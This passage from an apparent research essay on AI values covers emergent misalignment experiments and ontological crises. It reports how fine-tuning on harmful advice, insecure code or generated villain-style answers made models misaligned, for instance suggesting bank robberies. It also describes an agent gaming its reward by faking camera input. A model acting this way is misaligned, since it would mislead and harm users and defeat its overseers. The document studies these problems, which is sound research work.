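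They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the influential features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Further training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training on stories about villains evidently isn't enough to make a model answer like one. The form of the training examples seems to matter, because an example of an assistant's reply trains the model's own replies, while a story shows what a villain would say.

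### One evaluative feature or several?

If a model had a single direction for "bad", different kinds of harmful training should change the same parts of it. Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each copy's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by how far each head moved the model's activity towards misaligned answers. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs cut the misalignment rate from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial copy, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Replacing random sets of heads had much less effect. The final test used only nine questions, with 16 answers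 to each.

All three data sets consisted of advice, and this turns out to be important. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted a "misalignment direction" from copies of the same model trained on different data:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
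| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Removing the medical model's own direction from Olmo reduced its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. Misalignment was also most common on questions that the original model represented similarly to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and malice. Models that they only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern like this. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from particular data, and that the idea of a general evil persona is misleading.

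Their results are strong evidence against a single direction that controls bad conduct everywhere, but the third row of the table fits Osgood's dimension surprisingly well. The unpopular tastes included a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which harms nobody. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on such tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned, and treats this as evidence that misalignment can arise without malicious content. The result may also be a case of the overlap between axes. If "ugly" and "cruel" point in partly the same direction, training a model to prefer what most people find ugly could move it somewhat towards cruelty. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that such overlaps could affect how bad behaviour spreads, but nobody has yet shown that they caused this result.

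I think the most plausible reading is that models have several evaluative features that overlap within ordinary conversation but much less between conversation and code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that behaviour is mixed too. It measured eight kinds of bad conduct separately, and models with similar overall rates could differ markedly in which kinds had increased.

### Does a misaligned model hold bad values?

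Most of these experiments measure only how a model answers questions. If a model suggests a bank robbery, that is some evidence that it holds a value, but helping with one would be stronger evidence. The answers also aren't always malicious. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a copy of the insecure-code model. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the copy proposed to make kindness mandatory and build "empathy centers". According to that paper, fine-tuning weakened the model's usual restraint more than it gave the model new aims.

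A value should also be fairly stable. Wang and colleagues reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.5% with 35 training steps on correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but attributed this largely to a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, models could switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour several times. This looks more like switching among characters the model can still represent than like a stable value, although a model that played the villain for long enough would do as much damage as one that held bad values.

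### Whose evaluations?

The Gemma models closely matched ratings from a survey of Americans. That match doesn't show how well the models represent other people's ratings, or which view a model uses when nobody specifies one.

*Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model represents what a thing is, a question that comes before whether the thing is good. Haghighi asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a single trunk with branches and no roots. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), adding "I'm from Iran" produced stereotypical Iranian patterns and a desert, but still no roots. Roots appeared only when Haghighi wrote that everything in the world is connected. The model could evidently draw a tree as part of a larger network, but by default it drew a separate object. That default needn't reflect anyone's values, since it could come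 from photographs of trees, most of which don't show the roots.

The team also asked four chatbots, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, 14 questions. All of them described a human as a biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after a prompt to consider non-Western philosophies. The chatbots tended to name Western schools of thought individually but to group others under headings such as "African ontologies". Haghighi and colleagues asked each question only once and present the exercise as exploratory, so it can't show how common these defaults are. But it suggests that adding more varied data may not change them, because the alternatives were already in the models and appeared only on request.

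Defaults can also affect what a system remembers. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a simulated town in which language models control 25 characters. The model scores each event for importance, and the score helps determine which memories a character recalls later. By default, a breakup scores high and breakfast scores low, but someone who considers a shared breakfast a religious duty might want it to score higher. The model learned to make these judgments from human text, and they help determine what another part of the system takes into account.

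### One target or many?

Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis disagree about whether it extends to human values. Optimists argue that betrayal and fairness are natural abstractions, just as trees are, because they turn up everywhere in human affairs and help to predict what happens next. In their view, a model that had to predict the whole internet could hardly do without these concepts, and it is hard to imagine a simpler set that would work as well. One proposed test is to ask a model whether people would regard various actions as betrayals. The model passes if it is right in almost every case where three randomly chosen people agree.

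Others accept the hypothesis for concepts like trees but not for morality. They expect no limit to the number of valid moralities, so a learner could not find the correct one by observing the world. A compromise is that the world supplies a set of possible norms, but somebody still has to choose among them. Yudkowsky's separate objection, that human values are reflective, concerns the concepts a model uses for its own decisions, not its ability to predict our judgements.

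The theory of natural latents helps separate these positions. Suppose 60% of a large population think it wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, and 40% do not. If we divide the people at random into two large groups, we can learn the 60–40 split from either group, and once we know the split, studying one group gives us almost no further information about the other. The natural latent is therefore the pattern of opinion, including the disagreement. If we instead divide the population into two communities with separate traditions, the only judgements we can learn from either community are the ones they share.

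So there is a good case that a learner would find facts about what people value, but a much weaker case that it would find a single morality among them. The proposed test of betrayal avoids this problem by counting only the cases where people agree. A designer who wanted to have an optimiser pursue the "human values" inside a model would also have to handle cases where people disagree, for instance by following the majority or letting each community decide for itself. The model could accurately represent the results of both policies, but that would not be a reason to prefer either one.

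## What happens to an agent's values when its concepts change?

Suppose a designer has found the human values inside a model, decided what to do where people disagree, and built an optimiser to pursue the result. If the system keeps learning, its concepts may change and cause an ontological crisis, in which it has to reinterpret its goal before it can make plans. How it reinterprets the goal can affect what it pursues, so better concepts might change its values without anyone intending it.

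### Translating a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and is meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum theory, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.

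De Blanc's solution keeps the old utility function and translates the new states into old ones. Let O₀ be the states of the old model and O₁ the states of the new one. The utility function U gives a number to each state in O₀. The agent constructs a map φ from O₁ to O₀, and the utility of a new state s is then

U₁(s) = U(φ(s))

This is the composition of U with φ. The map φ can be probabilistic. If it translates a new state into a 50% chance of each of two old states, the new state's utility is the average of theirs.

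The result now depends on the map φ. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. He also wants φ to be nearly one-to-one when the models have nearly the same structure. He expects them usually to be this similar, because both describe the same world.

The method looks for φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. The maps should let each model simulate the other, in a version of bisimulation that tolerates errors. If the agent translates its current state from the new model into the old one, takes an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about sensor readings after translation.

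De Blanc measures errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one model gives outcome i a probability of pᵢ, and the simulation gives it qᵢ, the divergence in bits is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is 0 when the two agree, and it grows as the simulation gives less probability to outcomes that the model expects. Let Tˣ be a model's table of transition probabilities for action x, and let A be its table of sensor readings for each state. The agent chooses the maps that minimise

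Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscripts show which model each table belongs to, and each product is read from right to left. Utility doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent would choose the same φ whatever its goal was.

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation that de Blanc's program found and the resulting utilities for two goals. De Blanc's agent has the first goal, and we added the second.

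| New cell | Translation into old cells | Goal: right end | Goal: old second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to, as most people would expect. But an agent that wanted to stand in the second cell now values the middle cell about half as much as cell 2. It would give up a guaranteed place in the middle cell for any chance above 50.3% of standing in cell 2, if the alternative to cell 2 were worth nothing.

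That exchange rate came from a search for accurate predictions, not from anyone's choice, and it is close to one half because the corridor is symmetrical. We can't tell from the original goal whether the rate is right. In the old corridor, the second cell was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. If the programmer wanted the agent near a socket by the left wall, only cell 2 should count in the new corridor. If they wanted it two steps from a door at the right end, only the middle cell should count, and the translated goal sends the agent to the wrong place. Both purposes gave the same utilities in the old model, so the agent has no record of which one the programmer had.

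The middle cell also fits the old model badly. The new model predicts that moving right from there leads to cell 4, but a simulation that goes through the old model gives cell 4 only a 36% chance and cell 5 nearly 50%, a divergence of about 1.5 bits. Translating into the other model and back maps the middle cell to itself only 28% of the time. De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers the original information is true of the two ends but not of the middle.

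The program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several solutions that small changes couldn't improve, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped at one of the others could have ended up with different values. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. More computing power would help with the search but wouldn't settle the choice between the socket and the door.

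### Goals about observations

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own observations, or percepts. The list of possible sensor readings stays the same, even though the agent's theories about what causes them may change. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, for example, tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel, whatever it believes about what causes them.

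De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the agent's effects on the world, and a reward signal only stands in for those effects. An agent that values the signal may try to manipulate whatever produces it. In the corridor, an agent that valued the reading "right end" could do equally well by standing still and fixing a picture of the right wall in front of its camera.

The agent's percepts also don't determine what the second cell was for. The two middle cells of the old corridor look the same to the agent, so a goal about the second cell has to refer to a history of readings. A programmer could reward the agent for moving one step right after seeing the left end, or for stopping two steps before the right end. Either rule works in a corridor of any length, but only because the programmer has already chosen between the socket and the door.

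*Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents that revise their causal models, takes a similar position. It makes utility a special variable in the model and suggests that an agent can always determine its own utility, whatever else it observes, though the paper's results don't require this. The suggestion is reasonable for a gambler counting winnings, but it fits people in general less well, since they often care about things they will never observe.

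### Values that refer to somebody's model

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by Wentworth, starts from the fact that people care about the world itself, not just their beliefs about it. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a happy life, even though they may never find out. But happiness is a latent variable in that person's model of the world, as are most of the things people value, and some of these variables may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be truly happy. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do for this person.

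An AI trying to help a person can use the person's model, which may make poor predictions, or its own, which may not define the things the person values. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the task of finding what a latent variable in a model corresponds to, in the world or in another model. De Blanc considers a single agent whose model changes, whereas here the person and the AI have different models at the same time.

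Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds include a genocide in an obscure country, but few of the pictures show it. The person gives a low rank to the worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice the genocide in the others. The AI may conclude that people want such killings to stay out of the news. It would then have learned what affects the person's estimate of how good a world is, but the person cares about how good the world really is.

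Behaviour reveals even less about some values. Most people value the happiness of strangers their actions will never affect, so their choices can't show how much they value it.

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested a partial solution in a review of *The Pointers Problem*. Kosoy points out that people don't have one fixed world model, because they learn. Their values could refer to a basic model that leaves many details unspecified, and every detailed theory they consider would come with a map into it. A state in the detailed theory would get the same reward as the basic state it maps to. The formula is the same as de Blanc's, but the map is part of each theory from the start, so the agent doesn't have to search for one after a crisis.

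For the corridor, the basic model could have three states: "left end", "one step from the left end" and "further right". It wouldn't specify whether moving left from "further right" brings the agent to the middle state or leaves it where it is. Corridors of four and five cells both fit this description, and in both, cell 2 is one step from the left end. The discovery therefore doesn't change a goal about that state. But a basic model built around the right end would select the middle cell instead, so the result depends on the designer's choice of basic concepts, as it did on φ before. The basic model also has to be loose enough to fit the truth. If it requires ghosts, the agent has to interpret something as a ghost or reject every theory that leaves them out.

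### When the old concept survives

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes as a default that discovering what things are made of should not change what we value. Its example is a species that values warmth and then learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy. A warm room is still warm, so the species can go on valuing warmth under its new description. The principle recommends a way to respond to new theories and doesn't predict that every agent will follow it.

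De Blanc's opening example seems to be an easy case of this kind. Quantum theory has its own account of temperature, which agrees with the classical one for ordinary objects, so an agent that wants a warm region can keep that goal even if it has to redefine temperature. If the old concept is a natural latent and the new model makes the same predictions about the relevant observations, a theorem guarantees that the concept can be translated into the new model.

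*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a precise definition of an especially simple translation. It represents an ontology as a function λ that turns each possible course of events into a list of feature values. A linear ontology translation from λ̂ to λ is a linear function Ψ such that

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ)

for every course of events ξ. For example, suppose a farmer's model counts weeds, while an AI's model counts milkweed and lambsquarters separately. Adding the AI's two numbers gives the farmer's number, so Ψ exists, and the goal "as few weeds as possible" has an exact meaning in the AI's model. No function works in the other direction, because a total of ten weeds could include any number of milkweeds from none to ten.

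The exact translation treats a milkweed and a lambsquarters plant as equally bad. The farmer might disagree after learning that monarch caterpillars need milkweed. Someone who says "weeds" may never have considered whether to make exceptions, and a faithful translation of the old goal can't determine whether to make them.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a range of such cases in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview about how to extend concepts to new situations. If a system that recognises cars meets one in a slightly different colour, the only sensible way to extend the concept is to count it as a car. After an extreme change of ontology, what the system should do may be unclear. Armstrong considers this problem central to AI safety, partly because a system's abilities may extend to new situations more easily than its goals do.

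When people's concepts change, their values sometimes change too, but not always. Physics students rarely change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics, although the course replaces their picture of what everything is made of. People who lose or gain a belief in God often change their goals. The size of the change in ontology seems to matter less than whether it affects the concepts that their goals use.

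### Do goals stay fixed as intelligence grows?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky has stated a stronger version, which says that building an intelligent agent with a given goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve that goal. The opposite extreme is that all agents converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both the strong version and full convergence. Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. On this view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

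One of Taylor's arguments starts from ontological crises. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, but people usually state goals in terms of some ontology. If no translation into the new ontology fully preserves the old goal, becoming more intelligent will tend to change it. Taylor adds that some values require certain abilities. An animal that can't do mathematics won't value an elegant proof, and one whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal.

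Another argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it reasons. Different versions of the algorithm can settle on different probabilities for statements that can be neither proved nor refuted. In this respect the probabilities are like goals, which can differ between agents, rather than beliefs, which we might expect to converge. But they also change as the algorithm makes them consistent with one another, whereas we might expect values to stay the same. Taylor considers logical induction the best available model of reasoning with limited resources, and infers that real agents probably also contain components that are partly like beliefs and partly like values.

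Defenders of orthogonality have replied that the thesis is a claim about which designs are possible. Even the strong version is only about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. It can be true even if some goals are far more likely than others to emerge from training or competition, and a correlation between intelligence and goals among real agents doesn't refute it. This reading seems right, but it makes the thesis less useful for predicting the goals of trained systems.

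Commenters raised other objections to Taylor's argument:

- An arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent utility function stated in an ontology close to reality. Obliqueness would then restrict only goals stated in mistaken terms.
- The importance of giving AI good goals doesn't depend on strong orthogonality. It is enough that advanced systems don't all end up with the same values, which Taylor accepts.
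- Researchers have not found a satisfactory way to translate goals, but this is weak evidence that none exists. There might be a general procedure for moving a goal from any ontology to any other.

Taylor's answer to the last objection also applies to the corridor. Ideally, the new ontology agrees with the old one and only adds detail, as a count of two species adds detail to a count of weeds. Major changes in physics have not worked this way, so a translation has to distort something. An agent could choose a measure of distortion and minimise it, but Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than a matter of rationality. De Blanc's formula is one such measure. It gives the middle cell a utility of 0.503, and a formula that put more weight on distances from the right end might give a different utility.

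The corridor example also shows that a change of concepts can leave a goal intact, as it did with the goal of reaching the right end. It is unclear how often real goals are like that one. Taylor guessed that values are only about 3 degrees from full convergence, on a scale where 90 degrees would make them independent of intelligence, but admitted that it was unclear what the number measured. One commenter suggested 60 degrees instead.

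### The same preferences with different beliefs

Taylor also argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. If we double the weight an agent gives to every rainy situation and halve the utility of every outcome in those situations, the agent will make the same choices as before. An observer who saw only the choices couldn't tell which combination the agent had.

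The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory with a more general result of this kind, which Bolker (1967) set out in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. In most versions of decision theory, outcomes have utilities of their own, and probabilities matter only for choosing between uncertain prospects. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains why this can be hard to maintain. A refreshing swim with friends looks like an outcome, but the swimmer might get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might drown. How much someone wants the swim therefore depends on what they believe about cramp. Jeffrey's theory gives both a probability P and a utility U to every proposition, such as "I swim" or "I get cramp". If A and B can't both be true,

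U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The utility of a proposition is thus the utility we should expect if we learned that it was true.

Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences among propositions meet certain conditions, some pair of P and U represents them. He also proved that the pair is usually not unique. As Broome states the result, we can replace U with

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

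as long as we adjust the probabilities to match, ad − bc is positive, and every proposition keeps a positive probability. In other theories c is always 0, so we can change only the scale and the zero point of utility, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the probabilities stay the same.

A gardener who has to decide whether to plant seeds today shows what the extra freedom means. Rain would help the seeds, and the gardener hasn't yet made up their mind. Two descriptions fit the gardener's preferences:

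| What happens | First P | First U | Second P | Second U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, and it rains | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Plants, and it stays dry | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Waits, and it rains | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Waits, and it stays dry | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

On the first description, planting has an expected utility of 0.5 and waiting −0.5. On the second, the figures are 0.4 and about −0.67. The gardener plants either way. The two descriptions also agree about every other comparison, because for any proposition

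U′ = U / (1 + U/2)

which rises whenever U does, as long as U is above −2.

The beliefs are quite different, however. In the first description, the chance of rain is 1/2 whatever the gardener does. In the second, it is 5/8 overall, but 4/5 if the gardener plants and 1/3 if they wait, so planting is a sign of rain. Other descriptions with the same preferences put the chance of rain anywhere between 3/8 and 3/4. Watching how the gardener's preferences change after a weather report wouldn't help us tell the two descriptions apart, because they still give the same preferences once both take the report into account.

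Demski's essay *Probability is real and value is complex* presents the result geometrically. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability, P, and whose vertical length is P times its utility, U. The arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B. The agent prefers steeper arrows, so rotating all the arrows slightly changes every probability and utility but keeps the order of preference the same. Demski concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined" and have no meaning in isolation. Some readers were unconvinced, and one pointed out that we can first define probabilities by the consistency of a person's beliefs and bring in utilities later.

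### How far the result reaches

This freedom in choosing the probabilities disappears if the theory uses more information about the agent. Leonard Savage's rival theory also uses preferences about artificial gambles, such as winning a prize if it rains versus winning the same prize if it stays dry. If a gardener has preferences about all such gambles, only one set of probabilities fits them. Jeffrey objected that some of these gambles are causally impossible, since they may require a coin toss to determine the weather, and that people would have to imagine a world that works differently from their own. But an agent may also judge directly that rain is more likely than not. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* notes that adding such judgements as basic makes the probabilities unique, even in Jeffrey's theory.

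Unbounded utilities have the same effect. The adjusted probability of a proposition is its old probability multiplied by cU + d. If utilities have no upper or lower bound, any nonzero c would make this factor negative somewhere, and probabilities can't be negative, so c must be 0. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, by Bolker, describes the two possibilities geometrically, with either one probability function or a two-dimensional family of positive measures fitting the preferences.

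We can also look for beliefs outside preferences. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two representations can fix the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. An AI system may have a world model, pushed towards accurate probabilities by training on log loss, and a separate planner that uses those probabilities. If the world model assigns rain a probability of 1/2, an investigator can read this probability from the model and reject the second description of the gardener. This is harder with a network trained only by reward, which may have no separate part that makes forecasts.

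The result therefore gives Taylor's thesis limited support. It shows that an observer who knows only an agent's preferences can't always separate its beliefs from its values, but not that the two are mixed together inside the agent or that learning will change what the agent is disposed to do. Under the definition used here, the gardener has the same held values in both descriptions, because both imply the same disposition to plant. The descriptions differ in how strongly the gardener wants each result.

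The theorem also takes the list of propositions as given, so it doesn't cover a change of concepts. Suppose the gardener learns that "rain" includes ordinary rain and acid rain, which harms the seeds. The old preferences rank planting in the rain but not planting in acid rain, and neither description of the gardener contains a number for planting in acid rain.
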